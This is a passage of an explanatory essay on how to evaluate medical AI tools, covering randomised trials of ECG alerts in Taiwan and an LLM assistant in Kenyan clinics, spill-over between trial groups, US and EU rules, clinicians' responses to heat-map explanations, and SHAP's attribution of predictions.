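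VASSPR used fixed thresholds, while the learned rule takes each patient's condition into account. If early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, a rule that could tell them apart might save lives even though neither threshold did better on average. But the OVISS rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, so any benefit from individual treatment would have to come mostly from choosing the right hour for each patient.

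*Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic, due to finish in May 2026. It planned to enrol 300 patients and use software in the electronic health record to assign them to an early or a standard start. The trial mainly tests whether the software makes doctors start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses in the two groups, so it won't settle the matter. A larger trial could use similar software to show the learned rule's recommendation to randomly chosen doctors.

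VASSPR's records could provide a cheaper test first. Researchers could apply the rule to each patient at the moment the norepinephrine dose reached 0.1, pick out those for whom it would already recommend vasopressin, and compare their death rates between months with the lower threshold and months with the higher one. The threshold recommended each month had nothing to do with how ill the patients were, so the comparison would avoid the confounding in OVISS. If the early start lowered mortality among these patients but not among the others, that would be evidence that the rule identifies people who benefit. If it made no difference even to these patients, the lower mortality in OVISS was probably due to something other than the timing of vasopressin.

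## Opaque tools tested by randomised trial

VASSPR tested two recommendations that any doctor could understand. Researchers can also trial a tool whose workings nobody understands, and the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a good result can be reason enough to use it. Doctors already use some drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

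London adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. Doctors' judgement is opaque too, since they often can't say how they weighed a patient's age against her other illnesses. London concludes that a general preference for simpler models would cause deaths wherever those models are less accurate.

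London also interprets the pneumonia case differently from Caruana. He thinks the model correctly predicted who died under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a question it couldn't answer. He would restrict each tool to the task it has been tested for. He also thinks that even a simple model would have learned how dangerous asthma is if the records had included treatment, but that holds only if some of the asthma patients had gone without intensive care.

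The comparison with aspirin supports using opaque tools that have improved patients' outcomes in a trial, a much stronger requirement than a high AUC. London accepts this, and wants such trials before hospitals adopt a tool and regular audits afterwards. His worry about lost accuracy hardly applies to the pneumonia records, where a transparent model did as well as the opaque ones. It matters more for heart tracings and free-text notes, which Rudin's claim about tables of meaningful variables doesn't cover.

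### A warning from the electrocardiogram

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. If a patient's score was higher than those of 95% of people in earlier research, the doctor got a text message within minutes, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). The message, reported in The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*, warned of a high risk of mortality and added, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions," but didn't say what was wrong or what to do.

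The conference abstract *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality* reports a trial that randomised individual patients, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups. Patients didn't know which group they were in. For the control group, doctors read the ECG themselves, as usual.

| | With alerts | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
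|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Deaths within 90 days, high-risk ECG | about 16% | about 23% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Cardiac deaths, high-risk ECG | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast people die in the two groups, and a value below 1 means a lower death rate with the alert. The two approximate percentages follow from the hazard ratio of 0.69 and from the difference of seven deaths per 100 high-risk patients that the cardiologist Eric Topol reports in *When medical AI is lifesaving*. About a tenth of emergency and hospital patients score above the threshold, so seven fewer deaths per 100 of them amounts to 0.7 fewer per 100 patients overall. This accounts for the whole difference in deaths between the two groups, as expected if the alert caused it.

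This is much better evidence than any of the sepsis studies provided on deaths. Nobody can change a death rate by writing fuller notes or diagnosing milder cases. Topol had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI, and none had aimed mainly to reduce mortality. But a handful more deaths in the alert group would have made the overall result statistically insignificant. Many of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system buy the software.

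### Nobody knows exactly why it worked

The fall in cardiac deaths is large in relative terms but rests on small numbers. With roughly 800 high-risk patients in each group, it means one or two deaths instead of about 19. This accounts for only about two of the seven deaths avoided per 100 high-risk patients, so most of the benefit must have come from fewer deaths from other causes, which is surprising for a test of the heart.

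The score seems to measure how ill someone is in general. In the control group, a high score was associated with later deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart attacks. The score matched age, heart rate and a standard early warning score more closely than it matched the other ordinary measurements that Lin and colleagues examined. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. The alert may therefore have worked by making doctors look again at very sick patients, but Lin and colleagues say the exact mechanism remains unclear.

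If that is the explanation, a text message triggered by age, heart rate and the early warning score might have saved as many lives. We can't tell from this trial, because the control group got no alerts. A third group that got alerts from a simple scorecard would have shown what the neural network added. One trial in Thailand made a similar comparison between two kinds of sepsis alert.

Success with one ECG tool is also weak evidence that another will work. Some of the same researchers ran a randomised trial of a tool for detecting a weakly pumping heart and found similar mortality in the two groups, at 4.3% and 4.5% (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*).

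### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and treats complaints ranging from coughs to chest pain. In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, an assistant based on GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. Each time an officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to the model with a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern, yellow means the officer can choose whether to read the advice, and red means the officer must acknowledge the alert before continuing. In one case, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with diarrhoea. The model returned a red alert because the stool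 test had found no parasites, and the officer removed the drug.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the officers at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know about the tool, then read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits and marked errors. The published reductions imply roughly these error rates for the main study period:

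| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The reduction in test errors was no longer statistically significant once Korom and colleagues allowed for differences between officers and clinics, but the other reductions remained significant.

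The doctors on the panel judged the notes without seeing the patients, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. History-taking improved most, and an officer who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would look careless there. But fuller notes can't easily explain all of the improvement. The share of visits with a probably wrong main diagnosis fell from 26.5% to 23.2%, and officers with the tool also prescribed fewer unsuitable drugs.

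Patients reported little difference. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Staff filed seven safety reports about care in the group with the tool and five in the other, including one death in each. The reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts that the officer may never have seen.

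### Good advice, but no clear gain for patients

A more rigorous study of patients' outcomes began four days after that one ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Callers who didn't know which group a patient was in collected the information, and two family doctors reviewed each possible failure.

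Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were also consistent with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool and 401 saw officers without it; at another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients had the tool, the raw rates would make it look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

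Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. But officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573, and the reviewers considered the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. During the earlier study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts. In the trial, it added no incentives to use the tool.

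Most patients at such clinics also recover whatever the officer does. Suppose that 2% of treatments fail, that better decisions could prevent 30% of those failures, and that officers act on half of the advice that matters. The failure rate then falls to 1.7%. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, or 47,000 with the allowance Agweyu and colleagues made for patients who share an officer. They planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. A modest benefit is therefore still quite possible, although the result makes a very large one unlikely.

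Some real benefits may barely affect the average. In a report from Michigan Public (2026), an officer says that without the tool's warning she would have sent home an infant with a heart murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Even if she had missed the murmur, the infant might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

Reviewers in the trial again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. These comparisons involved few patients or rare diagnoses, but they strengthen the suspicion that part of the improvement was in the notes rather than in the care. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the choice trial planners face between outcomes close to the tool,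 such as the quality of notes, which are easy to attribute to it, and deaths, which matter more but have many other causes.

Doctors in richer countries have had similar results. Taj and colleagues describe a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without one.

### The effect of having a tool and the effect of following it

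Let Z be 1 if the staff have the tool and 0 if they don't. Random assignment of Z lets researchers estimate

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0],

the average effect of giving these staff the tool. It includes the advice they ignore, the time they lose and anything they learn. A clinic deciding whether to install the tool needs this figure.

A trial of an alert measures the combined effect of the treatments it prompts, but a doctor deciding whether to follow a particular alert needs to know the effect of each treatment. Suppose an alert leads doctors to move 200 of 1,000 high-risk patients to intensive care and give another 300 a new drug, and 70 fewer patients die. Intensive care may have saved 70 people while the drug did nothing, or it may have saved 100 while the drug killed 30. In either case the trial would show 70 fewer deaths, and the hospital would keep giving the drug.

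A tool that does well on average can still give harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a separate safety study at 16 Kenyan clinics, where the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases but included a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those visits, or about one in 22 of all visits. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

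Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't has the same weakness as comparing answered and unanswered sepsis alerts. An English trial of software that picks out people who may have an irregular heartbeat is another example. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that doctors diagnosed a rhythm disorder in 5.63% of the high-risk people assigned to screening and 4.93% of those assigned to usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the people who came for the test, the figure was 9.41%. The test probably found some disorders that doctors would otherwise have missed, but people with palpitations may also have been more willing to come. To learn the effect of a particular suggestion, researchers would have to randomise that suggestion, for example by showing it in only half the cases where the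 tool would make it.

### Spill-over between the groups

A trial underestimates a tool's effect if the control group also benefits from it. Suppose a tool cuts officers' error rate from 40% to 30%, and colleagues without it pick up enough good habits to reach 35%. The measured reduction will be five percentage points, although the tool achieved ten.

In Taiwan, a doctor who learned from the alerts what a dangerous ECG looks like could have used that knowledge for control patients too. Spill-over can also exaggerate a benefit. If an alert gets one patient the last intensive-care bed, a control patient may go without it and die, which would make the difference in deaths between the groups larger than the number of lives the alert saved.

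Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learned from the tool with one patient could affect how they treated the next. They also excluded patients seen by officers from both groups. Officers at the same clinic could still talk to each other, and in the survey for the earlier study, one clinician mentioned a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues who didn't have AI Consult. Some officers in the control group may also have used the tool during that study, which found that users made fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared.

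Randomising whole clinics would largely prevent this, but at a high price. Patients who share an officer or a clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less information. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per group and ρ measures how alike they are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a value of 1.5 for about 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Their 9,347 patients were then worth about 6,200 independent ones. With 16 clinics of about 584 patients each and the same ρ, they would have been worth about 2,200. With so few clinics, chance could also have put the best ones in the same group.

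Another option is to switch the tool on for everybody on some days and off on others. The Hospitalist reports on a trial at one of the Taiwanese hospitals in which the date determined whether 43,994 patients had an AI reading of their ECG for signs of a major heart attack. This keeps patients in the two groups from competing for the same bed on the same day, but doctors still remember what they learned from the tool on days when it is off.

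### When patients, staff or software change

The main reply to London is that a trial supports one way of using a tool in one place, and that software changes more easily than a drug. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in Taipei and Nairobi, but a predictor's output depends on the recording equipment, the staff's habits and the mix of patients, and its maker can replace it overnight. Korom and colleagues built AI Consult so that Penda could swap in a different language model. By the time the trial's results appeared, GPT-4o was well behind the best models, so a clinic that installs the tool today would probably use a version that may well be better but that the trial didn't test.

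A tool's benefit can depend on how staff use it as well as on the software. During the first month of the earlier study, before the coaching and while Penda was still fixing slow responses, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4.3% (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 11.1), compared with 12.7% afterwards. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might see only the smaller reduction.

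Knowing why a tool works helps to predict where else it will work. If the ECG alert saves lives by getting patients into intensive care, it will do little for a hospital whose intensive-care unit is always full, but if it works by prompting doctors to take a second look, it might help almost anywhere. London's argument gives too little weight to this use of explanations. Doctors know little about how lithium works, but they know what dose they are giving. A hospital that buys an ECG model may not know what has to match the trial for the model to have the same effect.

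An opaque tool can also fail without anyone noticing. A new ECG machine might distort the feature of the tracing that the model relies on, and a doctor who sees only "high risk" cannot tell. A transparent model can fail for the same reason, but an engineer who knew its inputs could work out what to check. London proposes regular auditing, but a fall in accuracy may mean either that the model has started to fail or, as in the heart-attack example, that the treatment it prompts is working.

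A hospital could tell the difference by continuing to withhold alerts from a small random share of patients. Many doctors would refuse to do that after a trial in which the alerts seemed to save lives. When the software changes, they might more readily accept randomly assigning patients to the old version or the new one, which would at least show whether the update had made things worse.

None of this evidence supports letting such tools act alone. In both Taiwan and Kenya, a clinician made the final decision, so the trials measured what the tool and the clinician achieved together. Blackman reviews the arguments over explainability in medical AI and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

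## Showing clinicians the reasons: does it help them catch a wrong prediction?

In Taiwan and Kenya, clinicians could overrule the software, and much regulation in the United States and Europe relies on clinicians to do so when the software is wrong. The legal reasoning is that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation can check it. With an opaque model, the clinician usually sees a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the inputs that contributed most to a prediction or a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that influenced it.

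### What American and European rules ask for

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the criteria. Exempt software works from ordinary medical information, such as test results, and doesn't analyse images or signals. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to "independently review the basis" for them so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

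The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its nonbinding guidance on these criteria in January 2026. For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. An opaque model can qualify, because the FDA accepts machine learning as a method and asks for the same background however complex or proprietary the software is. One of its examples of software that fails is a tool that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The maker says it trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or show which variables most influenced a recommendation.

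The FDA also considers automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It says this bias gets worse when a decision is urgent. It treats sepsis alerts as medical devices partly because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check them.

Even a clinician with plenty of time to check a prediction may not learn what they need to know to make the decision. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant to help with planning before the operation, provided it meets the other criteria. A doctor could review every input and validation result and still not know the patient's risk of dying without a transplant, which matters just as much when deciding whether to operate.

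A second agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patients' records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool since January 2025. These include who built and funded it, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how its maker will monitor it. The rule also called for references to any studies of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths, but it didn't require anyone to do such studies.

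Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that a new rule removes the legal backing for these labels, known as model cards. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. Clinical utility is a reasonable test for a label, but ONC never required the predictive tools themselves to pass it. A label can also be useful to people other than the bedside clinician, such as a hospital manager deciding which sepsis alert to buy.

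The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Such a system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing it must be able to stay alert to automation bias, and its maker must state its accuracy and monitor it after sale. These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes education. A system on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

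The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a system from that separate list seriously affects them. The list covers emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. The postponement didn't change this article's start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear how useful the right is before then.

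| Rule | Evidence of predictive performance | Evidence of effects on patients | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on exempt software | Description of validation studies | Not requested | Current, but not binding |
| ONC's labels for predictive tools | Required | References to any existing studies | In force for a few more weeks |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Stated accuracy, then monitoring | Not required by the Act | Applies from August 2028 |

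European medical-device law separately requires a clinical evaluation, which weighs a device's benefits and risks. Otherwise, these rules mostly concern how well a tool predicts and how it is monitored. That monitoring can be misleading once doctors act on the predictions, as the radiotherapy example showed.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They ran the experiment as a survey in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers asked each of them to read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and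 a chest X-ray, and to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

Two of the cases came without AI, to measure each clinician's unaided accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from one that Jabbour and colleagues had biased on purpose. One version of the biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The remaining case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations of the model's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray, which could reveal that the biased model was relying on something irrelevant, such as bone instead of lung.

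| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | – |
| Sound model | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model with explanations | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Because the interval is so wide, the experiment can't show that heat maps are useless. But even if the true improvement were 7.2 points, clinicians would have diagnosed these patients less accurately with the biased model and its explanations than with no AI.

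The biased model also lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the sound one raised it. At the rates in the table, a model that was sound for some patients and biased for others would need to be sound for about 80% of patients just to leave clinicians' average accuracy unchanged, or about 67% if it came with explanations. These are rough estimates from uncertain numbers, but they suggest that a hospital gains more by finding out how often a model is wrong than by attaching heat maps to it.

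A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model detected there. If the map highlights the lower part of a lung, the model may have responded to an infection, to fluid from a failing heart or to a blurred patch. The clinician can spot a mistake from the map only when it highlights an obviously irrelevant area, and even then, a busy clinician may assume that the area is relevant for some reason.

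The clinicians judged written cases with no patient at risk, and most of them weren't specialists in reading X-rays. An image model like this one wouldn't qualify for the American exemption. Other kinds of explanation might have worked better, and later experiments have tried several.

### Experiments since then

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews about 50 studies and rates only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant. Because the conditions came in that order, part of the first increase may be due to practice or a second look.

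Another of the eight studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. These ratings don't show whether heat maps lead to better decisions. A clinician in *Jabbour*, for example, could have found the biased model's heat map clear and still accepted its diagnosis.

Doctors' opinions of explanations may not match their use of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulation suite with a mannequin and the records of six imaginary patients with sepsis. They prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour, then saw an AI recommendation with explanations and could change their prescriptions. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look any longer at the explanations that came with them. The time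 they spent looking at explanations was also unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if doctors notice a strange dose by comparing it with the one they had in mind, without needing an explanation.

Some evidence also favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which software gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, clinicians did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the others. But the review also lists this experiment among three that found signs of over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

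The two findings are compatible, because explanations can improve overall performance while making wrong advice more persuasive. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are correct, and that clinicians without explanations accept 70% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. They make the right choice in 68 cases, accepting 63 correct recommendations and rejecting five wrong ones. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, clinicians make the right choice in 76 cases, but they follow six wrong recommendations instead of five. An experiment that reported only the total would show an improvement, even though the explanations made clinicians worse at catching wrong recommendations, which the law relies on them to do.

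*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) compares the most commonly studied influences. The AI's correctness and clinicians' prior attitudes toward AI had the most consistent effects. The effects of explanations and clinicians' expertise were less consistent. Clinicians given incorrect advice did worse, and according to the review, clinicians who trust a system that is wrong often enough can do worse than they would have without it.

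*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that doctors would eventually discover a bad model from the results of following it. In its experiments, participants saw an AI's classification of each patient, decided whether to give a treatment and learned what happened. Physicians, like other people, struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The task was much simpler than real practice, and nobody told the participants whether the AI had been validated, so they probably assumed that it had. But hospitals often introduce software under similar conditions.

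Few of these experiments separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having an explanation. Larger trials could borrow a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). For ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended insulin dose but, without telling the doctors, shuffled the reasons so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution. If doctors in a large trial were just as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the reasons would be reassuring them without helping them judge the dose.

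### How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, which the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a common post-hoc method for explaining predictions made from tables of data. It adapts the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and divides among them the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

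*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that Deasy and colleagues trained to predict deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables, without selecting them first. One of the strong predictors of imminent death was a visit from a priest. As an invented example, suppose a hospital has the following 1,000 patients and a model with only two inputs.

| | Patients | Deaths | Predicted risk |
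|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, no priest | 750 | 30 | 4% |
| Low blood pressure, no priest | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| Normal blood pressure, priest visited | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Low blood pressure, priest visited | 50 | 42 | 84% |

The average predicted risk is 12%. A patient with low blood pressure whom the priest has visited has a predicted risk of 84%, and SHAP divides the difference of 72 percentage points among the inputs. It starts at the average and reveals the inputs one at a time. While an input is hidden, SHAP fills it in with values from the other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

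If SHAP reveals the blood pressure first, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 84% = 21%, because the priest visited one patient in ten. Blood pressure adds 9 points, and the visit adds the other 63. If SHAP reveals the visit first, the prediction becomes 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 84% = 60%, because one patient in five has low blood pressure. The visit adds 48 points, and blood pressure adds the other 24. SHAP averages the two orders, so blood pressure gets 16.5 points and the priest's visit gets 55.5.

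With n inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are revealed. The factorials count the orders in which S comes before j. The 46 variables in the pneumonia records would have over 70 trillion possible sets, so programs use samples or shortcuts. Filling in hidden inputs from other patients can also create impossible people, such as a pregnant 86-year-old, and the shares then depend partly on what the model predicts for them.

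### Why a large share doesn't mean a large effect

The priest's visit gets more than three quarters of the 72 points, but turning the priest away would not save anyone. Staff call a priest because they or the family think the patient is dying. Deleting the visit from the record would lower the prediction from 84% to 14% without changing the patient's chances of survival.

Low blood pressure gets a much smaller share, although treating it might save the patient. The treatment might also do nothing, if both the low pressure and the danger come from an infection that the drug doesn't affect. SHAP can't distinguish these possibilities because it uses only the model and the records, which could be the same in both cases, as in the two-worlds example.

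An input's share of a score can even have the wrong sign for a decision. With the New Zealand heart-disease equations, SHAP would list a woman's blood-pressure tablets among the reasons for her high score. The tablets do raise her score in the equations, but that is no reason to stop taking them.

The shares also don't show how much the prediction would change if an input changed. Deleting the priest's visit lowers the prediction by 70 points, but its share is 55.5. Changing low blood pressure to normal lowers it by 30 points, but the share for low blood pressure is 16.5. A doctor can enter a different input to see how the prediction changes, but needs evidence about the treatment to learn how the patient would respond.

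People can mistake explanations of predictions for causes. Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn tested this in two experiments with 364 people in all (*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?*, 2022). Participants who were shown which change in an input would have changed an AI's prediction became more likely to believe that the input caused the outcome in the real world. Telling participants that such systems capture correlations, which may not be causal, weakened this effect.

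The participants were lay people, and explanations of that kind encourage causal thinking more directly than a list of SHAP shares does. Doctors know that a priest's visit doesn't cause a patient's death. They are more likely to be misled by an input that could plausibly be a cause, such as low haemoglobin or late treatment. The covid-19 model that made smoking look protective misled policy-makers at first despite its developers' warning, so a short warning in small print under a chart may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

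### Explanations for the people who build the model

A more modest defence of post-hoc explanations is that developers can use them to find faults, even if clinicians can't. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* observes that engineers want to see a model's inner workings for tasks such as debugging, while clinicians care more about whether the output makes medical sense. In the invented hospital, for example, if the priest started to visit every patient, the average predicted risk would jump from 12% to 60% while the real death rate stayed the same. A developer who saw the priest's visit at the top of a SHAP list could remove that input before anyone relied on the model.

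The same article describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues of models said to detect covid-19 in chest X-rays. Using heat maps and artificially altered images, they found that the models relied partly on shortcuts, such as text markers on the image, instead of signs of disease in the lungs. A model can learn such a shortcut when most of its covid images come from one hospital and most of its other images come from elsewhere.

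Heat maps are much more useful to developers than to clinicians. A clinician sees one heat map, and a highlighted corner could be a quirk of that image. A developer can look at a thousand, notice that the corner is highlighted every time, and cover it to see whether the predictions change. The developer can also fix the model, which a clinician can only ignore.

This defence is convincing for faults that look odd, but many of the faults in the earlier cases don't. Antibiotics are a medically sensible predictor of sepsis, so a developer could easily have been reassured to see them on a SHAP list. The inputs that SHAP ranked highest for the vasopressin rule looked just as sensible. An explanation can help a developer decide where to look, but finding nothing strange in it doesn't show that the model is sound. When a transparent model predicts equally well, the developer can read all of it instead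 of inferring faults from explanations of individual predictions.

As with the asthma curve, fixing a fault can make the model look worse. Removing the priest's visit from the invented hospital's model lowers its AUC from 0.83 to 0.68, so a developer rewarded for a high AUC has a reason to leave the visit in.

It therefore matters who examines a model. DeGrave and colleagues were investigating an approach that others had promoted, and had no product to protect. They needed images from several hospitals and models they could run as often as they liked. The plain-language descriptions in the FDA's guidance are meant for the clinician who uses a tool, and an outside researcher couldn't repeat that kind of investigation with only those descriptions.

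## Predictors of text, routes and orbits: do they learn what actions cause?

The covid-19 models learned a shortcut that happened to work on their training images. A larger model with more varied data might instead predict best by learning how the world produces those data. It could then answer questions about the effects of actions, even though its developers trained it only to predict. Large language models are the obvious candidates, since they begin by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text.

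Researchers call this kind of internal knowledge a world model. For a taxi driver, a street map is a world model. A causal world model also covers what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by giving a patient a drug.

### What an agent needs in order to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem that supports this hope. It concerns an agent, meaning any system that makes decisions to get a high score, in a world of variables linked by cause and effect. A diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and each variable has a probability that depends on its direct causes. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

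P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ).

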